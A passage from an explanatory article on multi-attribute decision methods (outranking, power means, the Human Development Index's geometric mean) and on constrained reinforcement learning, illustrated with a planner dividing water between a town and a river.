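Each plan is better than the previous one on water and affordability, so it has two thirds of the votes. The river loses 10 units at each step, which is below the veto threshold. Every plan therefore outranks the one before it, and the search ends with a dry river. The last plan does not outrank the first, because the river has lost 50 units overall, but a step-by-step search never compares the two.

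The weighted sum does better here. Each step gains two units in total and loses ten, so an optimizer that maximized the equal-weight average would not take the first step. Under outranking, votes don't depend on the size of a gain or loss, so tiny gains on two attributes outweigh a substantial loss on the third, and the veto limits only how much the river can lose in a single step. Applying ELECTRE I to all six plans doesn't solve the problem, because the kernel consists of steps 1, 3 and 5, which includes the dry river and leaves out the starting plan.

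An indifference threshold helps if the gains are small. With a threshold of 2 on water and affordability, a gain of one unit no longer counts against the earlier plan, so neighbouring plans tie. A search that moves only to strictly better plans then stays at the start. But if each step gains three units, the search still moves away from the start.

A more reliable remedy is to compare every new plan with both the starting plan and the current one. The search then rejects step 2, where river health is 20 below its starting value. River health can never fall below 35, so the veto has become a floor whose level depends on where the search began.

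### Is choosing the best option the purpose?

Defenders of outranking can reply that these tests rest on a misunderstanding of its purpose. Bouyssou writes that the method is not meant to describe a decision maker's preferences as accurately as possible. The decision maker is often a remote entity, such as a state or a firm, with only partly formed preferences, so there may be no "true" weights or veto thresholds to discover. Figueira and colleagues reject the assumption that a best decision exists before the analysis begins. In their view, the analyst and the decision maker build the model together and use it to explore and debate the problem.

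They defend another awkward property in the same way. In most ELECTRE methods, adding or removing an option can reverse the order of two others. Figueira and colleagues regard such a reversal as a useful warning that the evidence for ranking one above the other is weak, and they prefer it to a stable ranking that hides this weakness.

The reply is convincing when people make the final choice. Seven plans spread along the frontier are a reasonable starting point for a public meeting, and somebody there would notice the dry river. The participants can also use incomparability to identify which conflict they need to discuss. But an optimizer that has to select a plan and carry it out needs a rule for handling incomparable plans, and outranking alone does not provide one.

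### Outranking inside optimizers

Researchers have nevertheless built outranking into optimizers since at least 2010. Rivera, Coello Coello and colleagues (2021) explain the appeal in *Preference Incorporation into Many-Objective Optimization*. Many optimizers maintain a population of candidate solutions and discard those that others dominate. With four or more objectives, few solutions dominate others, so dominance gives the search little guidance. Solutions that are terrible on some objectives and nearly optimal on others are especially hard to eliminate. *An Ontology of Preference-Based Multiobjective Metaheuristics* (2016) describes an early response, the genetic algorithm NOSGA. It replaces dominance with outranking and searches for solutions on the Pareto frontier that no other solution strictly outranks.

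Rivera and colleagues combined outranking with ant colony optimization, a search method modelled on how ants follow each other's trails to food. Their program keeps an archive of good solutions and generates new ones near them. It then pools the old and new solutions and counts, for each one, how many others are preferred to it and how many it outranks. Solutions with a lower first count rank higher, and the second count helps to break ties. The best solutions go into the archive for the next round. Because the program counts over a finite pool, it can always produce a ranking, even if the comparisons contain cycles. Users can also enter weights and veto thresholds as ranges if they are unsure of the exact values.

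The researchers used 18 standard mathematical problems, each with 3, 5, 7 and 10 objectives, for a total of 72 versions. For each version, they simulated ten decision makers and ran the program 30 times per decision maker. They compared it with a similar ant colony program that had no information about preferences. The outranking program came significantly closer to the preferred solutions on 48 to 53 of the 72 versions, depending on the measure of distance.

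The researchers identified those preferred solutions by applying the same outranking model to 100,000 points on the frontier. The experiment therefore shows that outranking can steer a search towards the solutions the model favours, but it provides no evidence that people would favour them too. If the pool contained only the six plans from the constructed sequence, with no indifference threshold, the program's ranking rule would put the dry-river plan first, because no plan is preferred to it and one plan is preferred to each of the other five.

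Another algorithm, HESA, represents the decision maker's preferences by drawing on ELECTRE TRI, which compares each plan with fixed profiles. Fixed profiles avoid both cycles and the gradual slide, because the comparison doesn't depend on how the search reached the plan. Suppose the planner puts the boundary of "acceptable" at (40, 40), with the usual votes and a river veto threshold of 15. A plan outranks this profile if it has at least 40 units of water and a river no lower than 25. On the straight frontier, the acceptable plans run from (40, 60) to (75, 25), and the planner still needs another rule to choose among them. Maximizing V selects (75, 25), just as it would with an ordinary floor of 25 for the river.

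## Is there a middle way between full compensation and none?

The weighted power mean, which Bergup and colleagues used for the Bochum stakeholders, allows any degree of compensation between the weighted sum and the minimum rule. For the planner it is

M = (0.6w^p + 0.4r^p)^(1/p).

The parameter p, which Bergup and colleagues call γ, can take any value up to 1. At p = 1, M is the weighted sum V. At p = 0, the exponent 1/p is undefined, but M approaches the weighted geometric mean, w^0.6 × r^0.4, as p approaches 0. M approaches the smaller of w and r, whatever the weights, as p falls towards minus infinity.

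Economists describe the same scale by the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − p). This is the percentage by which the planner raises the ratio of water to river health when each unit of water for the town requires giving up 1 per cent less river health. It is infinite for the weighted sum, 1 for the geometric mean and 0 for the minimum rule. On the straight frontier, the best plan has w/r = 1.5^σ.

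| p | σ | Best plan | Value of (100, 0) | Value of (99, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (weighted sum) | infinite | (100, 0) | 60 | 60 |
| 0.5 | 2 | (69, 31) | 36 | 41 |
| 0 (geometric mean) | 1 | (60, 40) | 0 | 16 |
| −1 | 0.5 | (55, 45) | 0 | 2 |
| minus infinity (minimum rule) | 0 | (50, 50) | 0 | 1 |

On this frontier, any p below 1 keeps some water in the river, but the amount can be tiny. At p = 0.9, the best plan leaves the river at 1.7.

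The result still depends on the shape of the frontier. On the inward-bending frontier √w + √r = 10, setting p = 0.5 again leaves the river dry. The geometric mean selects (36, 16), a plan that no weighted sum of w and r can select.

### Is addition the problem?

The logarithm of the geometric mean is 0.6 ln w + 0.4 ln r, which is an additive value function with logarithmic curves. The larger of two positive numbers also has the larger logarithm, so the geometric mean and this sum rank plans the same way. The other power means also have additive equivalents, except for the minimum rule at the end of the scale.

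The river therefore runs dry because V falls so slowly as river health approaches zero, not because the terms are added together. Halving river health from 80 to 40 lowers V by 16 points, while halving it from 2 to 1 lowers V by only 0.4. Both halvings lower the sum of logarithms by the same amount, and the town needs 59 per cent more water to make up for either. With only 100 units to divide, the town soon cannot get another 59 per cent.

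When the worst attribute is near zero, the same property that protects it also allows a tiny improvement in it to offset large losses in the others. At (90, 1), for example, raising the river from 1 to 2 makes up for a fall in water supply from 90 to 57.

### What happens as the optimizer gets better at one task?

So far one unit of resource has produced one unit of either attribute. Suppose engineers repair leaks and recycle waste water, so that each unit taken from the river now supplies t units to the town, and let the scale for w run past 100. If the town takes x units, the planner maximizes

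0.6(tx)^p + 0.4(100 − x)^p

when p is between 0 and 1. (For negative p the planner minimizes this sum, which leads to the same condition.) At the best division, moving a little more water in either direction changes nothing, which gives

x/(100 − x) = 1.5^σ × t^(σ − 1).

Greater skill means each unit of supply takes fewer resources, which is a reason to put more resources into supply, but it also makes supply more plentiful, which is a reason to value the next unit less. The first effect is stronger when the elasticity is above 1, and the second is stronger when it is below 1. At exactly 1 they cancel, and the split stays at 60 to 40 however large t becomes.

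| Objective | River health at t = 1 | t = 10 | t = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| p = 0.5 | 31 | 4 | 0.4 |
| p = 0.2 (the Bochum value) | 38 | 25 | 16 |
| Geometric mean | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| p = −1 | 45 | 72 | 89 |
| Minimum rule | 50 | 91 | 99 |

At p = 0.5, the objective looks like a sensible compromise when the optimizer is weak, but an optimizer a hundred times better at supplying water nearly dries up the river. Every formula in the table except the minimum rule ranks B first, C second and A third, so stakeholders' choices among those three short-listed plans would not expose this risk or reveal whether their elasticity is above or below 1.

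A stakeholder who really held p = 0.5 at all levels would approve of the outcome, since the town receives nearly 10,000 units. But the town had been choosing between 40 and 55 units, and nobody asked what 10,000 would be worth to it.

The split depends only on the optimizer's relative skill at the two tasks, so it does not change if the optimizer becomes ten times better at both supplying water and restoring the river. Elasticities below 1 also have a drawback, because they send more resources to whatever the optimizer does worst. If each unit taken from the river supplied only a hundredth of a unit to the town, the minimum rule would give the town 99 units of resource and leave both attributes at about 1.

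### The Human Development Index

The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) faced this choice of formula with its Human Development Index (HDI), published since 1990, which combines life expectancy, education and income per person into one number for each country. The index takes the logarithm of income, then converts each component to a score between 0 and 1 using a fixed minimum and maximum. In 2010 the UNDP changed the HDI from the arithmetic mean of the three scores to their geometric mean.

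Klugman and Kovacevic (2011) give UNDP's reasons in *Measuring Wellbeing*. Under the old formula, the priority of health did not depend on how bad health already was. They argue that some compensation between the components makes sense, since education and money can help a disabled person communicate, but schooling is of little use to somebody who is starving. They chose an elasticity of 1 from the many values between full compensation and none because multiplying a component by a constant then leaves the ranking of countries unchanged.

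That advantage does not extend to moving the zero. The planner's assistant once rescaled river health so that a level of 40 scored 0 and a level of 60 scored 100. The geometric mean had ranked B first and A last, and the rescaling swapped them. Stretching the scale is harmless, but moving its zero from 0 to 40 makes the formula treat a river at 40 as if it were dry. A weighted sum's ranking can change when a scale is stretched, but not when its zero is moved. Klugman and Kovacevic accept that the choice of minimum levels matters under the geometric mean, and they recommend setting them at subsistence, below which a society would not be expected to survive.

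Martin Ravallion, then director of research at the World Bank, objected to the trade-off rates that the new formula implied. In *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*, Ravallion (2011) calculated how much extra income would keep a country's HDI constant if life expectancy fell by one year. For Zimbabwe, the poorest country, it was $0.51 per person per year, less than 0.3 per cent of mean income. A policy that lowered life expectancy there by a year and raised annual income by 52 cents per person would therefore have increased the country's HDI. In the richest countries, the equivalent amount was about $9,000. The highest valuation was more than 17,000 times the lowest, although mean incomes differed only 460-fold.

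With UNDP's minimum levels of 20 years and $163, the value of a year of life under the geometric mean is Y × ln(Y/163)/(L − 20), where Y is income and L is life expectancy. In an invented country with an income of $180 and a life expectancy of 50, this is about $0.60. The arithmetic mean, with the same minimum and maximum levels, would value the year at about $18.50, roughly a tenth of income. The geometric mean protects the worst component, as its designers intended. In this country that component is income, which is so close to its minimum that a very small gain in it makes up for the loss of a year of life.

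Francisco Rodríguez, head of research at the office that produces the index, defended the change in *What the New HDI tells us about Africa* (2010). He replied that the HDI measures capabilities, meaning people's opportunities to lead the lives they value, and is neither a utility function nor a measure of social welfare. Income adds almost nothing to capabilities in rich countries, so health looks enormously valuable there by comparison. Imperfect substitution produces such differences automatically, and Rodríguez thought a country struck by an HIV epidemic should clearly give health more priority than before. He noted that the new formula lowered Africa's average HDI only from 64.1 to 62.3 per cent of the world figure.

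In his rejoinder, *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*, Ravallion (2010) asked why anyone who thought trade-offs irrelevant would care how much substitution an index allowed, since substitution is a matter of trade-offs. He agreed that perfect substitution had been a flaw, but argued that Satya Chakravarty's generalization of the old index could have removed it with less objectionable trade-offs. Rodríguez had already objected to this proposal in his original reply, because it dropped the special treatment of income and Ravallion gave no ethical reason for doing so.

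The economist Marc Fleurbaey later offered a different defence in *On Human Development Indicators* (2018). He argues that an extra year of life is worth more to the person living it if they are healthy and comfortable, so it should add less to the index in Zimbabwe than in Italy. This does not make Zimbabwean lives a lower priority, because a measure of world welfare could give more weight to gains in the worst-off countries. The error would be to maximize the plain sum of national indices.

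Fleurbaey's argument is a better reply to the comparison between countries than to the 52 cents, which is a trade-off within one country. Rodríguez's reply is reasonable for a published measure that people read alongside other facts. It would not help if the HDI were an optimizer's objective, because the optimizer would act on every trade-off rate in the formula, including those that nobody meant as a valuation.

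UNDP has kept the geometric mean. According to UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025), the minimum income is now $100. In the invented country, that change alone would raise the value of a year of life from $0.60 to about $3.50. The index allows more compensation within education than between its three dimensions. It takes the arithmetic mean of adults' years of schooling and the years that children can expect, so that poor countries can make up for low schooling in the past by enrolling children now. For most countries, the choice of mean matters little. Benin's three scores of 0.628, 0.396 and 0.550 give an HDI of 0.515, and their arithmetic mean is 0.525.

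### Scores near zero

Under the geometric mean, a single zero makes the whole score zero, so every plan with a dry river is equally bad. Fleurbaey accepts this if the zero marks a catastrophe that makes everything else irrelevant. For elasticities of 1 or less, he therefore recommends either setting the zero to mark such a catastrophe or checking that the conclusions hold when the zero is set elsewhere.

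The property is awkward for an optimizer that learns from small differences in score. *C-MORAL* (2026) uses a geometric mean as the reward for training a language model to design molecules, because under an arithmetic mean the model could maximize one easy property by completely violating another. *OneTrans-GSR* (2026), on ranking recommended items, also uses a geometric mean but replaces every very low score with a small positive number, so that one bad score doesn't cancel out the others. It adds that the geometric mean doesn't guarantee improvement on every objective.

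The size of that number can change which plan wins. If the planner replaced every river score below 1 with 1, the dry-river plan would be worth 16, less than the 51 of (60, 40). If it replaced every river score below 20 with 20, the dry-river plan would be worth 53 and would win.

Values near zero are also hard to estimate. *An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning* (2021) gives an example, illustrated here with specific numbers. One group always scores 1. Members of a second, equally weighted group have a 1 per cent chance of scoring 1 and otherwise score 0, so their average is 0.01 and the geometric mean of the two groups' averages is 0.1. A sample of 100 people from the second group has a 37 per cent chance of containing only zeros, which would make the estimated geometric mean 0. The same sample would change the arithmetic mean only from 0.505 to 0.5. With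 suitable weights and probabilities, a reliable estimate of the geometric mean can require an arbitrarily large sample.

### Other partly compensating formulas

Suppose the planner uses compromise programming, one of the four methods that Martin and Mazzotta compared, with an ideal point of (100, 100) and worst levels of zero. The plan closest to the ideal minimizes

(0.6(100 − w))^m + (0.4(100 − r))^m.

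Martin and Mazzotta explain that the exponent m controls compensation. At m = 1 the ranking is the same as under V. At m = 2, the usual choice, the best plan on the straight frontier is (69, 31). As m grows without limit, only the larger weighted shortfall counts, and the best plan is (60, 40).

Decision makers must supply the ideal and worst levels as well as the weights and the exponent. The ideal may be a level they consider good enough, and this choice has a large effect. If 60 units of water are good enough for the town, and the planner measures each shortfall as a fraction of its range, the best plan at m = 2 moves from (69, 31) to (52, 48).

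Keeney's multiplicative form, developed in the 1970s for choices under risk, adds a term for how attributes work together. With w and r scored from 0 to 1, it is

U = k_w w + k_r r + (1 − k_w − k_r)wr.

The analyst asks the stakeholder to choose between full supply with a dry river and a gamble that gives the best level of both attributes with some probability and the worst level of both otherwise. The probability at which the stakeholder is indifferent is k_w, and a similar question gives k_r. If k_w and k_r add up to 1, the last term disappears and U is a weighted sum. If k_w is 0.3 and k_r is 0.2, half of the total value comes from having both attributes, and the best plan on the straight frontier is (60, 40). For any number of attributes, this form needs only one more number than a weighted sum, but it assumes that attitudes to gambles on some attributes do not depend on the levels of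 the others.

A saturating value function keeps the sum but lets an attribute's curve level off once people have enough of it. Suppose water scores 100(1 − e^(−w/50)), which is 63 at 50 units and approaches 100, while the river's score stays linear and the weights stay at 0.6 and 0.4. The best plan is then (55, 45). The HDI uses a blunter version, in which income above $75,000 per person adds nothing to a country's score. UNDP lists nine countries above that ceiling in 2023. To set a saturating curve, analysts have to ask how much is enough, so they need to ask about levels higher than any on a typical short list.

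The next table shows the results of these formulas in a drought that leaves only 50 units to divide, and after a tenfold improvement in the skill of supplying water. The multiplicative form there uses 0.3 and 0.2, and its water score continues in a straight line above 1.

| Objective | 100 units | Drought, 50 units | River health at t = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | (100, 0) | (50, 0) | 0 |
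| Geometric mean | (60, 40) | (30, 20) | 40 |
| Compromise programming, m = 2 | (69, 31) | (50, 0) | 90 |
| Multiplicative form | (60, 40) | (35, 15) | 22 |
| Saturating curve for water | (55, 45) | (50, 0) | 83 |

Compromise programming and the saturating curve protect the river well when water is plentiful, because the town soon has enough. In the drought, both give up all of the river's health to supply the town, because neither makes the last units of river health much more valuable than the others. Protecting the river in both cases requires a curve for water that levels off at the top and a curve for river health that falls steeply near the bottom.

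### Choosing the degree of compensation

Analysts using a power mean have to elicit p as well as the weights, which they can do with two trade-off questions. The planner's stakeholder would give up 1.5 units of river health for one more unit of supply at (50, 50), which fixes the weights. If the stakeholder would give up 0.75 units at (80, 20), p is 0.5, and if they would give up only 0.375, p is 0. These two answers differ by less than half a unit of river health, but they determine whether the planner starves the river as its skill grows. A third question, at a still lower river level, would test whether any single p fits.

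Researchers can also infer p from evaluations of whole outcomes. *Learning Social Welfare Functions* (2024) considers a decision maker who has given each action a numerical score for its overall value, and proves guarantees for learning p from these scores, whether or not the weights are known.

If people cannot agree on p, they can compare the policies that different values produce. In *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025) apply power means to rewards for different groups of people instead of different attributes, and warn that a small change in p can lead to a very different policy. Their algorithm builds a short list of policies, starting with the best one for a very low p. It then raises p until that policy might fall below a chosen fraction of the best achievable value, adds a new policy there, and repeats the process up to p = 1.

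They tested the menus on a simulated taxi service, aid after a simulated natural disaster, and data from an Indian health programme that must choose which mothers get a call from a health worker. In the health programme, one policy reached at least 92 per cent of the best value at every p they checked, and a menu of two reached 98 per cent. For the taxis, one policy reached only 66 per cent, and a menu of three reached 97 per cent. In each case, the best value was that of the best policy in a finite set trained in advance.

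The guarantee requires every reward to be above zero, and it weakens as the smallest possible reward approaches zero, because the maximum size of the menu grows with the logarithm of the ratio between the largest and smallest possible rewards. A planner could use the method to show stakeholders (69, 31), (60, 40) and (50, 50) and let them choose, which is easier than asking them for their elasticity of substitution. The stakeholders would have to choose again whenever the optimizer's skill changed, because the same values of p would then lead to different plans.

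## In reinforcement learning, is a constraint different from a weight?

In reinforcement learning, a program receives a number, the reward, after each action and adjusts its policy to collect as much reward as it can on average. Designers who care about several attributes can add them up into one reward, which requires weights, or they can maximize one reward and set limits on the rest. The usual model with limits is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), which Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, take from Eitan Altman's work of 1999. Each action brings a cost as well as a reward, and the problem is to

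maximize J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d.

Here π is the policy, J_R is its expected total reward, J_C is its expected total cost over an episode (one run of the task), and d is the limit. There can be several costs, each with its own limit.

In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) argue that a limit is often much simpler to specify than a weight, because it is hard to predict what level of an attribute a given weight will produce. A planner who sets a river-health floor of 40 knows the minimum river health to expect, whereas a weight of 0.4 led to a dry river on one frontier and a river health of 55 on another.

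### A weighted sum with changing weights

A widely used way to solve a CMDP is the Lagrangian method, which folds the limit into the objective:

J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d).

The Lagrange multiplier λ is a price per unit of cost, and it is never negative. Training alternates between two steps:

1. Keep λ fixed and improve the policy on reward minus λ times cost, using any ordinary learning algorithm.
2. Measure the cost. If it exceeds the limit, raise λ in proportion to the excess. If it is below the limit, lower λ.

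With a floor of 40 for the river, the planner maximizes V + λ(r − 40), which is 0.6w + (0.4 + λ)r minus a constant. For any fixed λ, this is another weighted sum, so it has the same weakness on the straight frontier. The best plan leaves the river dry if λ is below 0.2 and the town dry if λ is above 0.2. At 0.2, both attributes have a weight of 0.6, so every plan on the frontier ties. The correct λ is 0.2, because raising the floor by one unit lowers V by 0.2, but no fixed λ singles out (60, 40), the best plan that meets the floor.

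The method can still work because λ keeps changing. Suppose λ starts at 0.15 and changes by 0.001 for each unit of shortfall or surplus.

| Round | λ | Best plan at that price | River compared with the floor | Next λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | (100, 0) | 40 below | 0.19 |
| 2 | 0.19 | (100, 0) | 40 below | 0.23 |
| 3 | 0.23 | (0, 100) | 60 above | 0.17 |
| 4 | 0.17 | (100, 0) | 40 below | 0.21 |
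| 5 | 0.21 | (0, 100) | 60 above | 0.15 |

The sequence repeats after round 5. The river is dry in three rounds out of five and the town is dry in the other two, so the average plan is exactly (60, 40), although the planner never chooses it.

A weight fixes the rate at which the optimizer trades the attribute against its other goals, and lets the attribute's level vary. A constraint fixes the level instead, so the rate can vary. On a frontier that bends outward, the two can lead to the same plan. With a floor of 70 on the quarter circle, a fixed λ of about 0.19 selects only (71, 70). But a designer would need to know the frontier to find that λ.

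### Zero duality gap and mixed policies

For each λ, the highest value of V + λ(r − 40) over all plans is an upper bound on what the planner can achieve while meeting the floor, because the extra term never lowers the score of a plan that meets the floor. The dual problem is to find the λ that gives the lowest bound. The duality gap is the difference between that bound and the constrained optimum.

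On the straight frontier, the lowest bound is 52, at λ = 0.2. This equals the value of (60, 40), so there is no gap. On the inward-bending frontier, √w + √r = 10, the lowest bound is also 52, but the best plan that meets the floor, (0, 100), is worth only 40, which leaves a gap of 12 points.

Paternain and colleagues proved that CMDPs have no duality gap, even though they are not convex problems. The theorem requires bounded rewards and at least one policy that stays strictly within every limit. The proof relies on the fact that, for any policies P and Q, some policy takes each action in each situation exactly as often as someone who followed P 40 per cent of the time and Q the rest. Its expected reward and costs are then the same mixture of the values for P and Q. The same is true for any other percentage, so the set of achievable combinations of expected reward and costs is convex.

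Mixing also closes the planner's 12-point gap. Each year, the planner could give the river everything with probability 0.4 and the town everything otherwise. The expected levels are then 60 for water and 40 for the river, and expected V is 52, which no single plan on the inward curve comes close to. The floor holds on average, but the town has no water in two years out of five. Zero duality gap guarantees that the right multiplier yields the best achievable expected value, but not that expected values are the right thing to limit.

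Real programs usually represent policies with neural networks, which can't reproduce every policy exactly. Paternain and colleagues show that the resulting gap becomes as small as one likes if the network can approximate policies closely enough. But this result depends on knowing how the environment behaves. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example in which uncertainty in the model of the environment makes the gap positive.

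### A task that no fixed weights can specify

In *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues show that these ties cause problems even in a very simple task. A robot must spend at least a third of its time at each of two sites and as much of the remaining time as possible at its base. From the base it must go to one of the sites, and from a site it can stay or return to the base. If the robot chooses between its two options by tossing a fair coin at every step, it spends a third of its time in each place, which is the best solution.

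Suppose the designer gives the robot a reward of 1 for each step at the base, λ₁ for each at site 1 and λ₂ for each at site 2. If λ₁ and λ₂ are both below 1, the robot spends half its time at the base, which leaves too little time for the two sites. If λ₁ is above 1 and larger than λ₂, the robot stays at site 1 forever. If both equal 1, every policy earns the same reward, including one that never leaves site 1.

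Such ties are probably common. Maximizing a weighted sum never requires randomness, because some optimal policy picks a definite action in each situation. Constrained problems often do require it, and when they do, the Lagrangian with the correct multiplier must have at least two optimal policies, one with randomness and one without. The amount of randomness can be small, however. *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* proves that with K limits on long-run averages, a policy never needs to randomize in more than K situations, provided there are finitely many situations and actions and a technical condition holds.

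An engineer therefore can't just stop Lagrangian training at some round and use the latest policy. In the planner's table, that policy would leave either the river or the town dry. The engineer could instead save the policy from every round and pick among them at random, but storing thousands of neural networks is impractical.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues propose state augmentation, which adds the multipliers to what the program observes, so that it learns how to act for every value they might take. After training, the multipliers continue to change while the program acts. In the patrol task, λ₁ rises while the robot is away from site 1 and falls while it is there, so λ₁ tracks how much more time the robot needs to spend at the site.

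Under the paper's assumptions, the long-run averages meet every limit with probability 1. The average reward is at most ηB²/2 below the optimum, where η is the step size of the multipliers and B is the largest amount by which a single step can miss or exceed its target. In a simulation with four areas that required 20, 15, 10 and 5 per cent of the robot's time, all 100 runs met all four requirements. The guarantees cover only long-run averages, so the robot may neglect an area for a while and make up for it later.

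### Exact penalties

A designer can avoid the ties by penalizing only shortfalls. The planner would maximize

V − κ × max(0, 40 − r),

where κ is the penalty for each unit below the floor. On the straight frontier, taking a unit of water from a river that is already below 40 raises V by 0.2 and costs κ. Giving another unit to a river above 40 lowers V by 0.2 and earns no bonus. If κ is greater than 0.2, the best plan is therefore (60, 40) and no other plan ties with it.

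Such a penalty is exact, meaning it gives the same solution as the constraint. The objective is then an additive value function whose curve for the river bends sharply at 40. *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) trains with this kind of penalty and proves that it is exact if κ is at least as large as the largest Lagrange multiplier. *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) gives a version for convex problems. If the problem isn't convex, κ may have to be larger. On the inward curve, a κ of 0.3 exceeds the multiplier of 0.2, but the dry river still scores higher, with 48 points to 40. κ has to exceed 0.5 there.

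If the penalty is 0.05 times the square of the shortfall, it has no sharp bend at 40, and the river on the straight frontier settles at 38 because the first units of shortfall are barely penalized. *Model-based Chance-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Separated Proportional-Integral Lagrangian* (2021) reports that squared penalties lead to serious violations when their weight is small and to rapid oscillation when it is large.

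An exact penalty can also stop working when the optimizer improves. Suppose again that each unit taken from the river supplies t units to the town. Taking one more unit below the floor then changes V by 0.6t − 0.4, so the floor holds only while κ is at least 0.6t − 0.4. A penalty of 5 is far more than the 0.2 needed at t = 1, but it fails once t exceeds 9. At t = 10, a plan that meets the floor scores 376. The dry-river plan scores 600 before the penalty and 400 after it, so the optimizer dries up the river.

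Suitable penalties also differ widely between tasks. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested eight fixed multipliers to find the largest one up to which a program kept more than 75 per cent of its unconstrained reward. That multiplier was 1 in one environment, 10 in two others and 30 in another two.

An adaptive multiplier λ can adjust to the optimizer's skill, because it keeps rising as long as the river is below the floor. At t = 10, it has to rise from 0.2 to 5.6. With the step size in the planner's table, λ rises by 0.04 per round when the river is dry, so this takes 135 rounds, and the river is dry in all of them. This does no harm in a simulator, but it would if the program were learning while controlling a real river.

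Larger steps shorten the delay but make the multiplier overshoot. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, traced violations during training to such overshoots and oscillations. They adjusted the multiplier with a PID controller, a tool from control engineering that also responds to the current size of the excess and how fast it is changing. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) uses a more elaborate controller to reduce the remaining oscillation.

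### How averages bring compensation back

A limit on expected cost prevents extra reward from offsetting extra cost, but it still lets low-cost episodes offset high-cost ones. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) gives an example with a limit of 25. A policy with a cost of zero in 90 episodes out of 100 and a cost of 100 in the other ten has an average cost of 10. This is well within the limit, even though the cost in one episode out of ten is four times the limit. The multiplier can't correct this, because it responds only to the average.

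Researchers have proposed several stricter limits:

- **Chance limits** restrict how often something bad happens, for example by requiring that at most 5 per cent of episodes cost more than 25.
- **Tail-risk limits** apply to the average of the worst episodes. The usual measure is conditional value at risk (CVaR), here the average cost of the worst tenth.
- **Per-episode limits** require every episode to stay within the limit. Wachi and colleagues call them "almost sure" limits because they must hold with probability 1.

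The table applies these limits to Tetteh and Fleming's example, in the last row, and to three invented policies.

| Cost in 100 episodes | Average | Episodes above 25 | Average of worst tenth | Limits of 25 that it meets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 in all of them | 20 | 0 | 20 | all four |
| 0 in 96, 50 in 4 | 2 | 4 | 20 | expected, chance, tail-risk |
| 0 in 96, 600 in 4 | 24 | 4 | 240 | expected, chance |
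| 0 in 90, 100 in 10 | 10 | 10 | 100 | expected |

A chance limit doesn't depend on how bad the bad episodes are, so a policy whose rare failures cost 600 can satisfy it. The tail-risk limit rules out that policy, but it still lets harmless episodes offset harmful ones within the worst tenth. In the second row, six harmless episodes offset four that cost twice the limit.

Even a per-episode limit lets safe moments make up for harmful ones, because it applies to the episode's total. If a robot is limited to 25 steps inside a danger zone per episode, it can take all 25 in every episode. That may be acceptable if the harm is wear on a machine, but not if one step in the zone can kill someone. Wachi and colleagues also describe limits that must hold at every step, which rule out compensation between moments. A limit on a total or average allows compensation within whatever it covers, so a designer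 has to decide whether safety in one year, episode or moment can make up for harm in another.

A limit on the expected number of unsafe steps also limits the probability of ever entering an unsafe state, because that probability cannot exceed the expected number. A limit of 0.05, for example, guarantees a probability of at most 5 per cent. But it can be much stricter than necessary. If one episode in a hundred has 50 unsafe steps and the rest have none, the probability is 1 per cent but the expected number is 0.5, ten times the limit. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise notes that a suitable expected-cost limit can imply a probability limit, but that the two are not equivalent.

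Chance limits are hard to optimize directly, so programs often use approximations. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) uses the mean and variance of the cost to calculate a cautious bound on the risk of exceeding the limit. *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models the rare episodes with very high costs and has the program learn from them more often.

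For per-episode limits, *Saute RL* (2022) adds the unspent part of the limit to what the program observes, so that it can become more careful when it has used most of it. Once the cost exceeds the limit, the program receives a severe penalty, in theory an infinite one, instead of its usual reward. On a task in which a simulated car drives to goals past hazards, the worst 1 per cent of episodes under an ordinary Lagrangian method had a cost of at least 64. With the new method, at least 99 per cent of episodes had zero cost, and the average reward was only slightly lower (2.81 instead of 2.91). *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) replaces the infinite penalty with a bounded one, which makes it possible to prove how far the program can fall short in reward and how much it can violate the limit.

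### Do trained programs meet their limits?

Early methods often failed to meet even limits on average cost. Constrained policy optimization (CPO), which Joshua Achiam and colleagues published in 2017, is designed to keep the policy within the limit at every update. OpenAI's Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks from 2019, made such methods easier to compare, and simple Lagrangian methods performed competitively on it. *GUARD* (2023) found that Lagrangian methods were generally the safest, while methods based on CPO tended to keep rewards high at the expense of safety.

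*CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest recent comparison between fixed weights and limits. It tests methods on eight simulated robot tasks at three levels of difficulty, for 24 combinations. Each program trained for 500 million steps, and each run was repeated with ten random seeds. The paper counts a method as safe on a task if its average cost per episode after training was below 25. All the methods in the table except FOCOPS and CRPO are versions of PPO, a standard learning algorithm.

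| Method | Safe, easiest level (of 8) | Safe, middle level (of 8) | Safe, hardest level (of 8) | Highest reward among safe methods (of 24) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, which ignores cost | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| PPO with cost subtracted from reward | 7 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| PPO with a Lagrange multiplier | 7 | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| PPO with a PID-controlled multiplier | 8 | 4 | 7 | 1 |
| PPO with a penalty that rises after violations | 5 | 6 | 6 | 8 |
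| PPO with the Saute RL method | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| FOCOPS, which restricts each policy update | 6 | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| CRPO, which alternates between reward and cost | 6 | 5 | 3 | 3 |

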